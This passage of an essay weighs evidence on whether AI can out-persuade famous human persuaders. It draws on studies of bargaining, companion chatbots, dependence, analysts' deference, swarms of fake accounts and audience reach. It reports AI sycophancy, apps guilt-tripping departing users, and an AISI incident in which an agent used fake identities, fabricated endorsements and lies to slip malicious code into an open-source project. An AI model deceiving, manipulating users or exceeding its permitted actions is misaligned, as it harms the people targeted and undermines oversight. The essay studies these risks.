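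Weaker models can negotiate badly. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), pairs of negotiators bargained over a price. People settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range both sides could accept. Several of the AI sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, although their instructions forbade it. These were small, cheap models, so the result is poor evidence about the best ones.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that their models worked out accurately what the other side valued but did not reliably use this knowledge to get better terms. The models often gave the other side what it wanted without securing what they valued most in return, and the final deal depended heavily on the opening offers. When the researchers made the models spell out what they wanted for each concession, the individual moves looked cleverer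 but the deals were no more efficient. Human negotiators who are good at reading emotions had a similar problem, because their counterparts got the gains.

Better models seem to bargain better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI agents negotiated supply contracts with one another, and the more capable models captured more of the available gains and signed fewer contracts that were bad for them. But the study compared them with a mathematical ideal, not with people, and none of these studies tested a leading AI against professional negotiators. Success at policy argument may not carry over to negotiation, because giving the other person more information helps a debater but often hurts a negotiator.

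### From paid strangers to ordinary life

Hackenburg and colleagues limit their claims to the people they tested. The participants had signed up for paid research, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may respond differently. The persuaders were strangers to the participants, whereas a friend or doctor starts with trust. The experiments did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Human persuaders may also do better by voice or in person than by typing, although the researchers cite experiments in which video messages were only slightly more persuasive than text.

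In an October 2026 essay, Linch doubts that AI is yet an expert persuader outside the laboratory. The essay sorts persuasive ability into four tiers: the median person, the median professional at his own job, the human peak, and superhuman persuasion. Its examples of the human peak are famous persuaders, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person. Linch's best guess is that current AI lies between the median person and the median professional.

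This contradicts the 2026 experiments less than it seems to, because Linch counts not only conversation as persuasion but also mass movements, relationships, new ideologies and control of attention. A machine could win every typed argument about government policy and still be worse than most marketing managers at persuasion in this broader sense. Linch also relies mainly on an overall impression that AI persuasion has had little visible effect on the world, rather than on the experiments.

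The impression is evidence, since expert persuasion at almost no cost should have some effect we could see. But the effect might be small or hard to see for other reasons. Few organisations may have tried to use AI this way, companies restrict what their models will do, and people seldom notice covert persuasion when it succeeds. Linch acknowledges that laboratory studies and current practice may not show everything the models can do, and that research lags behind new models. Linch is moderately uncertain about the guess.

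Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), written for the newsletter Transformer. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention or to change a view they already hold. The experimenters paid participants about £12 an hour for their attention, but a campaign would have to get the attention of people who have other things to do.

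Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. AI conversations cost almost nothing, but the saving is only 25–52% because finding someone to talk to costs nearly as much as before. A more persuasive AI can also have less total effect than a human if it reaches fewer people. If an AI moves each listener by 12.9 points and a debater moves each by 8.3, the AI has to reach about 64 people for every 100 the debater reaches to have the same total effect. Reaching people is easier where they already talk to an AI every day for their own reasons.

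## Whether AI can build dependence and isolation

An AI that someone talks to every day could have years of contact with that person, as Applewhite had with his followers. Persuaders with that much time rely on attention, memory, intimacy and dependence, and often on separating the person from everyone else. Chatbots can already give a person more attention than any human can, but there is little evidence that they cut many people off from their friends.

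### Attention, memory and intimacy

Unlike a Moonie recruiter, a chatbot can answer everyone at any hour. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) attributes users' attachment partly to this availability and to their impression that the program never gets annoyed or judges them. Users therefore confide in it more, which deepens the attachment.

Chatbots now have memory as well. In April 2025 OpenAI began to let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, so it can bring up a quarrel the user mentioned months ago. But a company can change its chatbot overnight. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. Users of the companion app Replika have reported intense feelings of loss after similar changes, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026). Their grief is good evidence of attachment,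 but an AI with plans of its own could lose its followers when the company updates it.

Intimacy grows as people confide. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), some participants came to depend on a chatbot's advice after repeatedly telling it their problems and receiving support. One felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to. A high-demand group normally has to separate a recruit from friends, but this person was already isolated.

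### Trials of chatbot use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial. The researchers, seven from MIT and four from OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, impersonal or free choice).

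The table gives regression coefficients, which allow for each person's score at the start. A positive number means a higher score at the end.

| Outcome and scale | More daily time with the chatbot | Engaging voice instead of text, for equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | −0.05 | +0.03 (could be chance) |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.11 |
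| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.04 | −0.04 |

People who talked longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to talk. A failing marriage, for example, might have made someone both talk more and feel lonelier. The voice comparison is closer to a true experiment, and its effects are tiny. It isn't fully random either, because the engaging voice led people to talk longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). The people in each group who spent equal time may therefore differ in other ways.

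Over the four weeks, average loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly. Every group used a chatbot, so the season rather than the chatbots could have caused both changes. Dependence was also low, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week, and the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which combines this trial with data from ordinary ChatGPT use, found signs of dependence mainly among the heaviest users, such as the top tenth. Most people used ChatGPT for neutral or practical purposes.

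The chatbot did little to isolate anyone. Among participants who typed, on average 23% of its messages reminded them of the value of human connection and 15% suggested social activities, whereas cult leaders tend to discourage both.

Another trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

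These volunteers may not resemble people who seek out a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Continued use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with people. AI companions could therefore isolate people slowly without criticizing their friends, though the survey cannot rule out that unhappy people withdrew first. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether, and the share among the other 743 is unknown.

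Other studies have found benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users who are becoming dependent, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Some Replika users report both less loneliness and more dependence. Such contented users would be more useful to a persuader than miserable ones, because they have less reason to leave. But none of these trials asked people to do anything for the chatbot that they would otherwise have refused, so they measure attachment but not how much influence it might give the chatbot.

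### Pressure to stay

Some companion apps put pressure on people who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues examined how six popular apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes. Roughly two in five replies used emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at a secret, or carrying on as if the user needed permission to go. One app, designed for mental wellness, used none of these tactics, so companion apps can evidently work without them.

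De Freitas and colleagues also tested these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective produced up to 14 times as much further conversation as a plain goodbye, partly because people who receive a plain goodbye seldom write again. The extra few minutes of conversation came from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics made people more inclined to give up the app.

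### Delusions and self-harm

Bereaved families have sued chatbot companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had talked to one of its characters for months. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and told him that his brother knew only what he had chosen to show him, while ChatGPT had seen everything. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can urge a user to seek help and also discourage him from confiding in his family.

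Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in 2025 talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and ChatGPT reassured him. He stopped believing in the discovery when he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. Unlike the people in Jonestown, Brooks could get a second opinion within a minute.

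Doctors have mostly published single cases and small collections. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues gathered 17 publicly reported cases in *Delusions by Design?* (2025). Danish psychiatrists searched the records of about 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Staff don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher.

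OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of planning or intending suicide. With about 800 million weekly users, those percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates include users in distress from any cause.

The five questions show how little can be concluded from the published cases:

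1. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even thousands of unreported cases would be a tiny share.
2. Lonely or ill people may be more likely to hold very long conversations, though Brooks had no known illness.
3. Chatbots had no guards or money to use, but lack of sleep, drugs or a lost job contributed to some cases.
4. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, according to a 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues. At that rate, more than 200,000 of ChatGPT's users would do so in a year even if it were harmless.
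5. Similar stories of flattery, sleepless nights and grand discoveries recur among strangers. This is some evidence that chatbots contribute, but journalists also look for stories that resemble the last one.

The background rate could also hide a serious effect. If ChatGPT raised the number of new psychotic disorders among its users by 1%, about 2,000 more people would fall ill each year, far more than the published cases but hardly noticeable in national statistics. The speaker in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the understanding of causal links "still quite immature".

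The most plausible explanation is that chatbots usually meet people who are already vulnerable and make some of them worse, mainly by agreeing with them. Brooks's case suggests they can also draw in people who seemed well. But nearly all these delusions grew out of the users' own hopes and fears, so they are weak evidence that an AI could instill a chosen belief in a chosen person.

### Conversations that weaken judgement

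In *Who's in Charge?*, a paper from early 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for milder harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They used an automatic tool to find conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, their value judgements or their actions. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 6,000 had potential to distort actions.

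These rates are per conversation, not per user. If the risk were the same for everyone, someone who had 100 conversations a year would have about a 7% chance of at least one of the first kind. The risk almost certainly varies, since the researchers found that a crisis or major disruption in the user's life increased it. The tool measured only potential, because the researchers could not follow people after they closed the window.

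Users at first rated the affected conversations positively, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. Satisfaction is therefore a poor safeguard, as it was for the Peoples Temple members who gladly sold their houses to move to Guyana.

### Fifty analysts and their assistants

Experts doing familiar work can also defer to an AI. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The underlying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts. Each had about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to work out whether an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative had raised productivity, and to recommend expanding or ending it.

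The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the assistant would favour. The researchers told the assistant to argue honestly for that option and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

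Across the four decisions about method, they chose the assistant's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the assistant favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%).

Many analysts had no preference for the assistant to overcome, so this is weaker evidence of extraordinary persuasive power than it appears. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the assistant gave its view first in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When both methods are acceptable, an analyst loses about as little by following a sensible suggestion as a magician's spectator loses by taking a forced card.

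The analysts who had already taken a side are a better test. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 60% of them switched when the assistant disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. An assistant that can change most of these experts' minds within an hour is clearly persuasive, but the analysts were new to agricultural data, and nobody tested how often a human colleague would have changed their minds.

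The assistant's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the programme. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that in the main analysis chance would produce an effect this large about 7% of the time, even with a lenient test that counts only effects in the expected direction. But the earlier choices shaped the numbers on which the analysts based their recommendations. Someone who knew only how the first four coins had landed could have predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common answer. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

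When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the assistant's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the assistant. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the assistant's. Repeating a good argument is reasonable, but managers and readers will take the analyst's signature as evidence of a second, independent opinion.

The experiment does better on the five questions than any famous case. Everyone who used the assistant counts in the results, coin flips provide the counterfactual, and the assistant repeated its success across about 200 decisions using only words. Selection is a minor problem, since 11 of the 61 analysts the researchers recruited chose to work without an AI. The main weaknesses are that the experiment used only one invented task and that the researchers registered their plan after 17 people had started.

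The assistants also had benefits. Analysts with an assistant finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those without. Serious errors were made by 3 of the 50 analysts with an assistant and 6 of the 11 without. The 11 had less experience on average, which may explain part of the difference.

### Comparison with coercive control

A chatbot can imitate part of each element of coercive control by talking, but the rest requires power over the person's home, money or body.

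| Element | What a chatbot can do by talking | What requires other power | How the user can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Criticise friends, fill the evenings | Turn visitors away, move the person far from family | Phone a friend |
| Monitoring | Ask questions and remember the answers | Follow the person, search a phone or bag | Stop confiding, delete the history |
| Rules | Ask for daily conversations or secrecy | Enforce obedience | Ignore them |
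| Punishment | Express disappointment, turn cold | Hit the person, lock the door, withhold food | Close the app |
| Control of money | Give bad advice | Keep the wages, cancel a card | Ask someone else |
| Preventing departure | Plead, create guilt or curiosity | Use guards, take a passport, threaten to keep the children | Close the app |

Everything in the last column is easy for someone who is well and has other people to turn to, but a lonely teenager at three in the morning or someone in a manic episode may be unable to do any of it. In terms of the earlier formula for why members stay, closing an app takes little effort, but someone with nowhere better to go may expect even less benefit from life without it. That person may stay even if the chatbot does nothing to make leaving hard.

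### Intended and unintended influence

Much of this influence was probably unintended. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. OpenAI traced the problem partly to training that rewarded replies users liked. If people like conversations that distort their judgement, such training can produce more of them without anyone intending it. The pressure on users who say goodbye is harder to classify as intended or unintended, because a company could instruct a model to apply it or the model could learn it from data on what keeps users talking.

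An assistant can influence people even when it has no assigned preference. When the researchers let Claude Code choose for itself, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Many analysts could therefore all be following one model's habits while believing they reached a conclusion independently. No single cult leader has had that kind of influence over people who never met, but the influence serves no purpose unless someone chooses the habits.

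A persuader with a goal has to move people toward it, including those who want something else. The analyst experiment is the best evidence that an AI can do this, because coin flips determined the direction, but the decisions had no personal consequences for the analysts. In the companion studies, users were deeply attached, but the AI had no persuasive goal. A convincing test would combine a relationship lasting months, a goal assigned by the researchers, and a choice that mattered to the user. The romance-scam trial came closest, but it lasted only a week.

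## Whether AI can supply crowds, authority, money and reach

Famous persuaders had crowds, titles, money and an audience, while a chatbot alone with one user has only the conversation. The fake betting shop in the long con needed several dozen hired actors. Software accounts cost far less, so of these four advantages, AI seems most likely to make crowds cheaper.

### Imitation crowds

The mark in the betting shop mistook a gang for independent strangers, and this kind of mistake can make people much too confident. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and any stranger picks the right one 60% of the time. If five independent strangers agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If one person secretly runs all five accounts, a reader who takes them for strangers can be 88% sure when the evidence justifies 60% at most.

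Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how AI could supply fake crowds on a large scale. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, and adapt to people's responses. Such a swarm needs little human supervision and can work across several platforms. One operator might run thousands of personas, which could like one another's posts and spread the same view in communities that normally disagree. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same text on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

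Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as things that may happen, and there is little sign yet of swarms in use. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, distinguishes swarms from simple botnets and from invented personas run by people. It finds that the components already exist but that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed". The Zurich researchers' secret Reddit experiment was smaller and simpler. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), 34 accounts posted about 1,500 comments in four months, or roughly 13 a day in total. The accounts tailored replies to individual users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics, guessed from past posts, so the experiment is evidence about disguised individuals more than about crowds.

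The best-known human operation of this kind, the fake Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016, had little measurable success. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout would miss, and that AI would remove some of the limits on human staff. But removing those limits would not have helped much if the other 99% of users still saw hardly any of the posts.

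A laboratory experiment gives some idea of what an imitation crowd adds. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five AI agents. The agents presented the same arguments regardless of their number, so any additional effect came from the number itself. When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents shifted opinions more than one did, but five did not. One participant in the single-agent group reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group.

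Participants did not find the agents' view more credible when more agents held it. This was sensible, since they knew they were talking to AI agents, which may all draw on the same data. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted when five agents all opposed them because they felt their freedom to choose was threatened. With about 30 people in each group, however, the difference between three and five agents could easily be chance. A covert swarm might have a larger effect, because its targets would think the accounts belonged to independent people.

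AI agents can take over a group's shared language if they make up enough of the group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), randomly paired players described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds and saw their partner's description after each round. When 12.5% of the players were AI agents, the agents adapted to the humans, and the group agreed slightly more than an all-human group did. Agreement fell when a third or half of the players were agents. At 75% it recovered, but the group adopted the agents' wording, with words such as "triangle" replacing "rabbit". People at first resisted expressions from partners they thought were AI, but adopted those expressions as they became the norm.

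Most people care little whether a shape looks like a rabbit, so this is weak evidence about politics or religion. It does suggest that the proportion of agents matters as well as their number. On a forum with 20 regular users, 60 false accounts would make up 75% of the total, which a swarm could easily supply. Reaching the same proportion on a large social network would take three false accounts for every real user.

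An AI may not need fake accounts to shift public opinion, because it could edit posts that real users write, and a search for fake accounts would not detect this. The simulation in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had a language model edit people's posts about abortion on a real social network. The edits made the posts more favourable to abortion, and the more users adopted the model, the more favourable the average opinion became. The size of this effect depends on the simulation's assumptions about how people respond to what they read.

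### Deference to AI advisers

Many people treat AI as an expert, even though it has no uniform or medical degree. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. They went along with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65%.

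Some of the AI advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they had not learned to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became warier of a deceptive AI, but mostly after they had confidently seen through one of its lies. The questions in this study were too hard for that, since students who answered them without help got 47% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

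A good record makes a later lie more effective. In one of the experiments, 24 people received four correct answers from an AI and then an argument for a false one. Their confidence moved about 46 points towards the false answer, roughly as far as it moved for everyone who had the reliable adviser. The trickster's small early payout works the same way, and an honest assistant builds such a record through everyday use. However, the false answer concerned the question each person had felt least sure about.

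Authority may explain little of the gap between 83% and 65%. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI persuaded people much more than a bare statement of which answer the AI thought correct. If people were simply deferring to a machine, the bare statement should have persuaded them nearly as well. The AI may instead have argued better than the human advisers, who were other participants. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

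Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college fees. Claude told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. Both versions moved opinion by about 0.36 points on a five-point scale. The estimated difference between them was 0.00, and the data are compatible with a gap of up to about 0.07. Labels are therefore a poor defence against persuasion, though people may still have a right to know what they are talking to.

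Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that people probably see other humans as more fallible than machines (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Her research suggests that users who know more about AI models are harder to persuade.

### Money, status and company

Much of what looks like persuasion between people is exchange. An employer pays wages, a car dealer offers a test drive, and the Moonies gave their guests meals and company. An AI that can only talk has no money to spend and no jobs to give out. If exchange accounts for most of the results famous persuaders got, an AI could argue better than any of them and still achieve less.

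The objection is strongest for money. A chatbot can already give people company, and most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance, so it has something to offer in exchange. It could also offer some status, since a swarm of chatbots can act as admirers. Scam compounds win victims' trust with invented profits and a small real payout. But someone who wants a salary or a promotion will eventually notice that it hasn't arrived.

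An AI can also spend its operator's money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. One version of the ad offered a dollar, and another offered no payment.

| | No payment | $1 offered |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on advertisements | $199.74 | $96.35 |
| Spending on gift cards | – | $168.00 |
| Conversations with at least one message | 55 | 102 |
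| Cost per conversation, including running the AI | $3.68 | $2.64 |

The total cost of each conversation was 28% lower with the payment, but the two campaigns ran one after the other, so something else may have changed between them. The dollar paid only for the conversation, so any persuasion had to come from the chatbot.

Paying people to act does not require changing their minds, so an AI with a large budget could get a lot done without being a good persuader. A rich person could do the same without AI. The AI would first have to earn the money, steal it or get it from a backer, which would give banks and police a chance to notice.

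### Reach

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on how far a message moves each person who sees it, and too little on how many people see it. For a chatbot that has to recruit its own audience, there is a further step:

people changed = people who see the invitation × share who talk × effect per conversation

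The middle term is the source of a widely repeated statistic. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature that *Science* published in August 2026, says that only 73 of 8,000 people who saw an advertisement were prepared to talk politics with an AI for a dollar. The figure comes from the same study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, in which 8,253 people saw the paid advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message, and 73 wrote at least two.

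The response rate to the advertisement was about 0.9%, which is fairly ordinary for an online advertisement. Many of the other 99% probably scrolled past without reading it, rather than refusing to discuss politics with an AI. Still, the rate shows how hard it is for a stranger to start such conversations. If 130 million American adults saw the advertisement, about 1.1 million would hold a two-message conversation. With a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, that would win about 57,000 votes.

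The estimate that Simon cites, $48–74 per persuaded voter for AI and $100 for ordinary campaigning, comes from the same study. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in real life, and the median answer was 14%. The comparison is generous to the AI because it uses the lowest answer, 1%, for advertisements but assumes that the chatbot would keep its full effect. At 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote (0.05 ÷ 0.007), and the chatbot would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive.

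An AI that people already use doesn't have to recruit anyone. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users. If a chatbot could move 130 million of its existing users by 5 points, it would win 6.5 million votes, over a hundred times as many as the advertisement would. This is an upper limit, because most users ask about other things and don't want to hear about immigration, and a chatbot that kept raising the subject would soon attract complaints. Slightly biased answers to questions users do ask would be harder to spot. Huxiu mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose that one. If both books were equally appealing, the recommendation changed the choice of 18 people in every 100, though people lose nothing by picking one book over the other.

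The company that runs the chatbot could use its audience, and so could a model with aims of its own that the company had not noticed, but an outside campaigner could not. Hitler's party got a comparable advantage in 1933 by taking over German radio.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent used several of these means of persuasion on a real person without anyone telling it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could solve a security exercise on a simulated network. It had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

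In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where anyone can propose changes. It researched the project's maintainers and submitted the code under a false identity. When the maintainer did not accept it, the agent created a second identity that posed as an independent developer and endorsed the first. AISI called this "fabricated social proof", according to SecurityBrief UK. After another rejection, the agent claimed that the harmful part had been an accident, made superficial changes and tried again. It also sent messages and files directly to other people. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected one of the files opened it only in an isolated environment.

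AISI's agent had a crowd of two, no reputation and at most a few days, so its failure is weak evidence about what many agents could do with more time. One maintainer's refusal also tells us little about how others would respond. AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, but agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions.

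The case is better evidence that AI agents will try such methods. The agents deceived people only as a way to finish the task. Some coordination also arose without a plan. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer could read the code, so he did not have to decide whether the second developer was real. Private firms that checked Madoff's trading protected themselves in the same way. This defence is weaker when people can't inspect what they are accepting or have too little time to do it.

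A human operation had come much closer with the same approach. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems rely on. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its tired volunteer maintainer was too slow, and he made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor into computers that used the software. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it within weeks because his logins were taking about half a second too long. The operation took more than two years on one project, and an AI could keep up the same effort on hundreds of projects at once.

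## Whether persuasion has a ceiling near the best humans

An AI that ran hundreds of operations like the one against XZ Utils would need patience, but no more skill than the people behind Jia Tan. The last premise of the argument from famous persuaders is the stronger claim that an AI can become better at persuasion than any human has been. Human cases can't establish that directly. It depends on whether something limits every persuader, human or machine, to roughly the level of the best people.

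### When a record is not a limit

Scott Alexander compared famous persuaders to the coldest weather in Athens, from which Socrates could not have learned how cold things can get. Alexander's inference works for temperature because Socrates had seen only one city's winters, and because whatever kept Athens warm has no effect inside a refrigerator.

Perhaps 100 billion people have ever lived. If talent for persuasion followed a bell curve, the best of them would be about 6.7 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten times as many people would be only about 7.0 above it. Most of those people never had an audience, so the real sample is smaller, but a larger population would still raise the maximum only slightly. An AI, however, may not share the limitations of the best human persuaders.

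An AI can surpass the best human persuaders if they were limited by their own abilities, just as a car can outrun the fastest sprinters, whose legs limit them to about 45 km/h. But if the limit came from the people being persuaded, it would apply to an AI too. Even a perfect hypnotist would find that some people hardly respond, because suggestibility is a fairly stable trait of the subject. Alexander's inference from famous persuaders to superhuman AI is therefore weak for tasks whose results depend mostly on the target.

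Both the persuader and the audience can limit persuasion. The elite debaters lost to AI largely because they could not produce facts as fast. The AI won over more of the initial opponents than any group of humans did, so the best humans were evidently not at the limit for that task. But nobody knows how many of the opponents who resisted the AI a better persuader could have won over.

### Adding every style together

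Another argument is that each great persuader appeals to some people but not others, so an AI that had mastered all their styles could persuade anyone whom any of them could persuade.

Suppose there are 100 styles, and each succeeds with 5% of people. If the styles work independently, 95% of people resist any one of them, and 0.95^100, or 0.6%, resist them all. The AI could reach the other 99.4%. The answer changes completely if the same people keep responding:

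| Who responds | 1 style | 10 styles | 100 styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each style wins an independent 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| Half of people have a 1% chance with each style, half have a 9% chance | 5% | 35% | 82% |
| Only a fifth are susceptible, and each style wins a quarter of them | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| The same 5% fall for every style | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Every row has the same first column, so we cannot determine which row is true from the success rates of individual persuaders. We would need to know whether the people who followed Hubbard would also have followed Applewhite.

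Even the top row assumes that the AI can try all 100 styles on each person. Few people will sit through more than a handful of pitches, and a failed attempt can make them wary of the next. With three styles picked at random, the AI would reach only 14%. To do much better, it would have to guess early which style suits the person. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models and gave some of them information about the participant, such as age, politics and their stated reasons for an opinion. On average this increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points, and no method of tailoring added more than one point.

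The evidence is mixed on whether different persuaders succeed with the same people. Past victims of fraud are unusually likely to fall for other swindlers, which suggests that some people are susceptible to many approaches. But in the bargaining experiment with twins, results depended more on the pairing than on either person, which suggests that style matters.

The closest test is in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes, then invited the adults to sign a real petition with their name and email address, for causes including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, the models followed one of eight sets of instructions. Seven relied on a single method, such as stirring emotion, building up from small commitments or helping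 the person plan how to act. The eighth let the model combine all seven.

The single methods raised the share of participants who signed by 16.2 to 21.2 percentage points, and the mixture raised it by 23.7. If each of the seven methods had independently persuaded 16.2% of participants, the mixture could have persuaded about 71% (1 − 0.838^7). It did only slightly better than the best single method, so the methods probably worked on many of the same people. This evidence is limited, because a seven-minute conversation is too short to use seven methods fully, and one AI model following different instructions varies less than Hubbard and Hitler did.

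The conversations also increased signing mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause. This resembles the third row of the table, in which a limited group is open to persuasion and additional styles soon have no one left to win over. However, this evidence is about petitions, and opinions moved mainly among people who had not been supporters.

### Chess and the low ceiling

Some doubters think persuasion has a low skill ceiling. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI far outperforms people at chess because human slowness is a serious handicap there, and that few real tasks are like this. They think persuading people to act against their own interests has a high "irreducible error", meaning that much of the outcome depends on chance and other things nobody can control. They also think trained humans are already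 near the limit.

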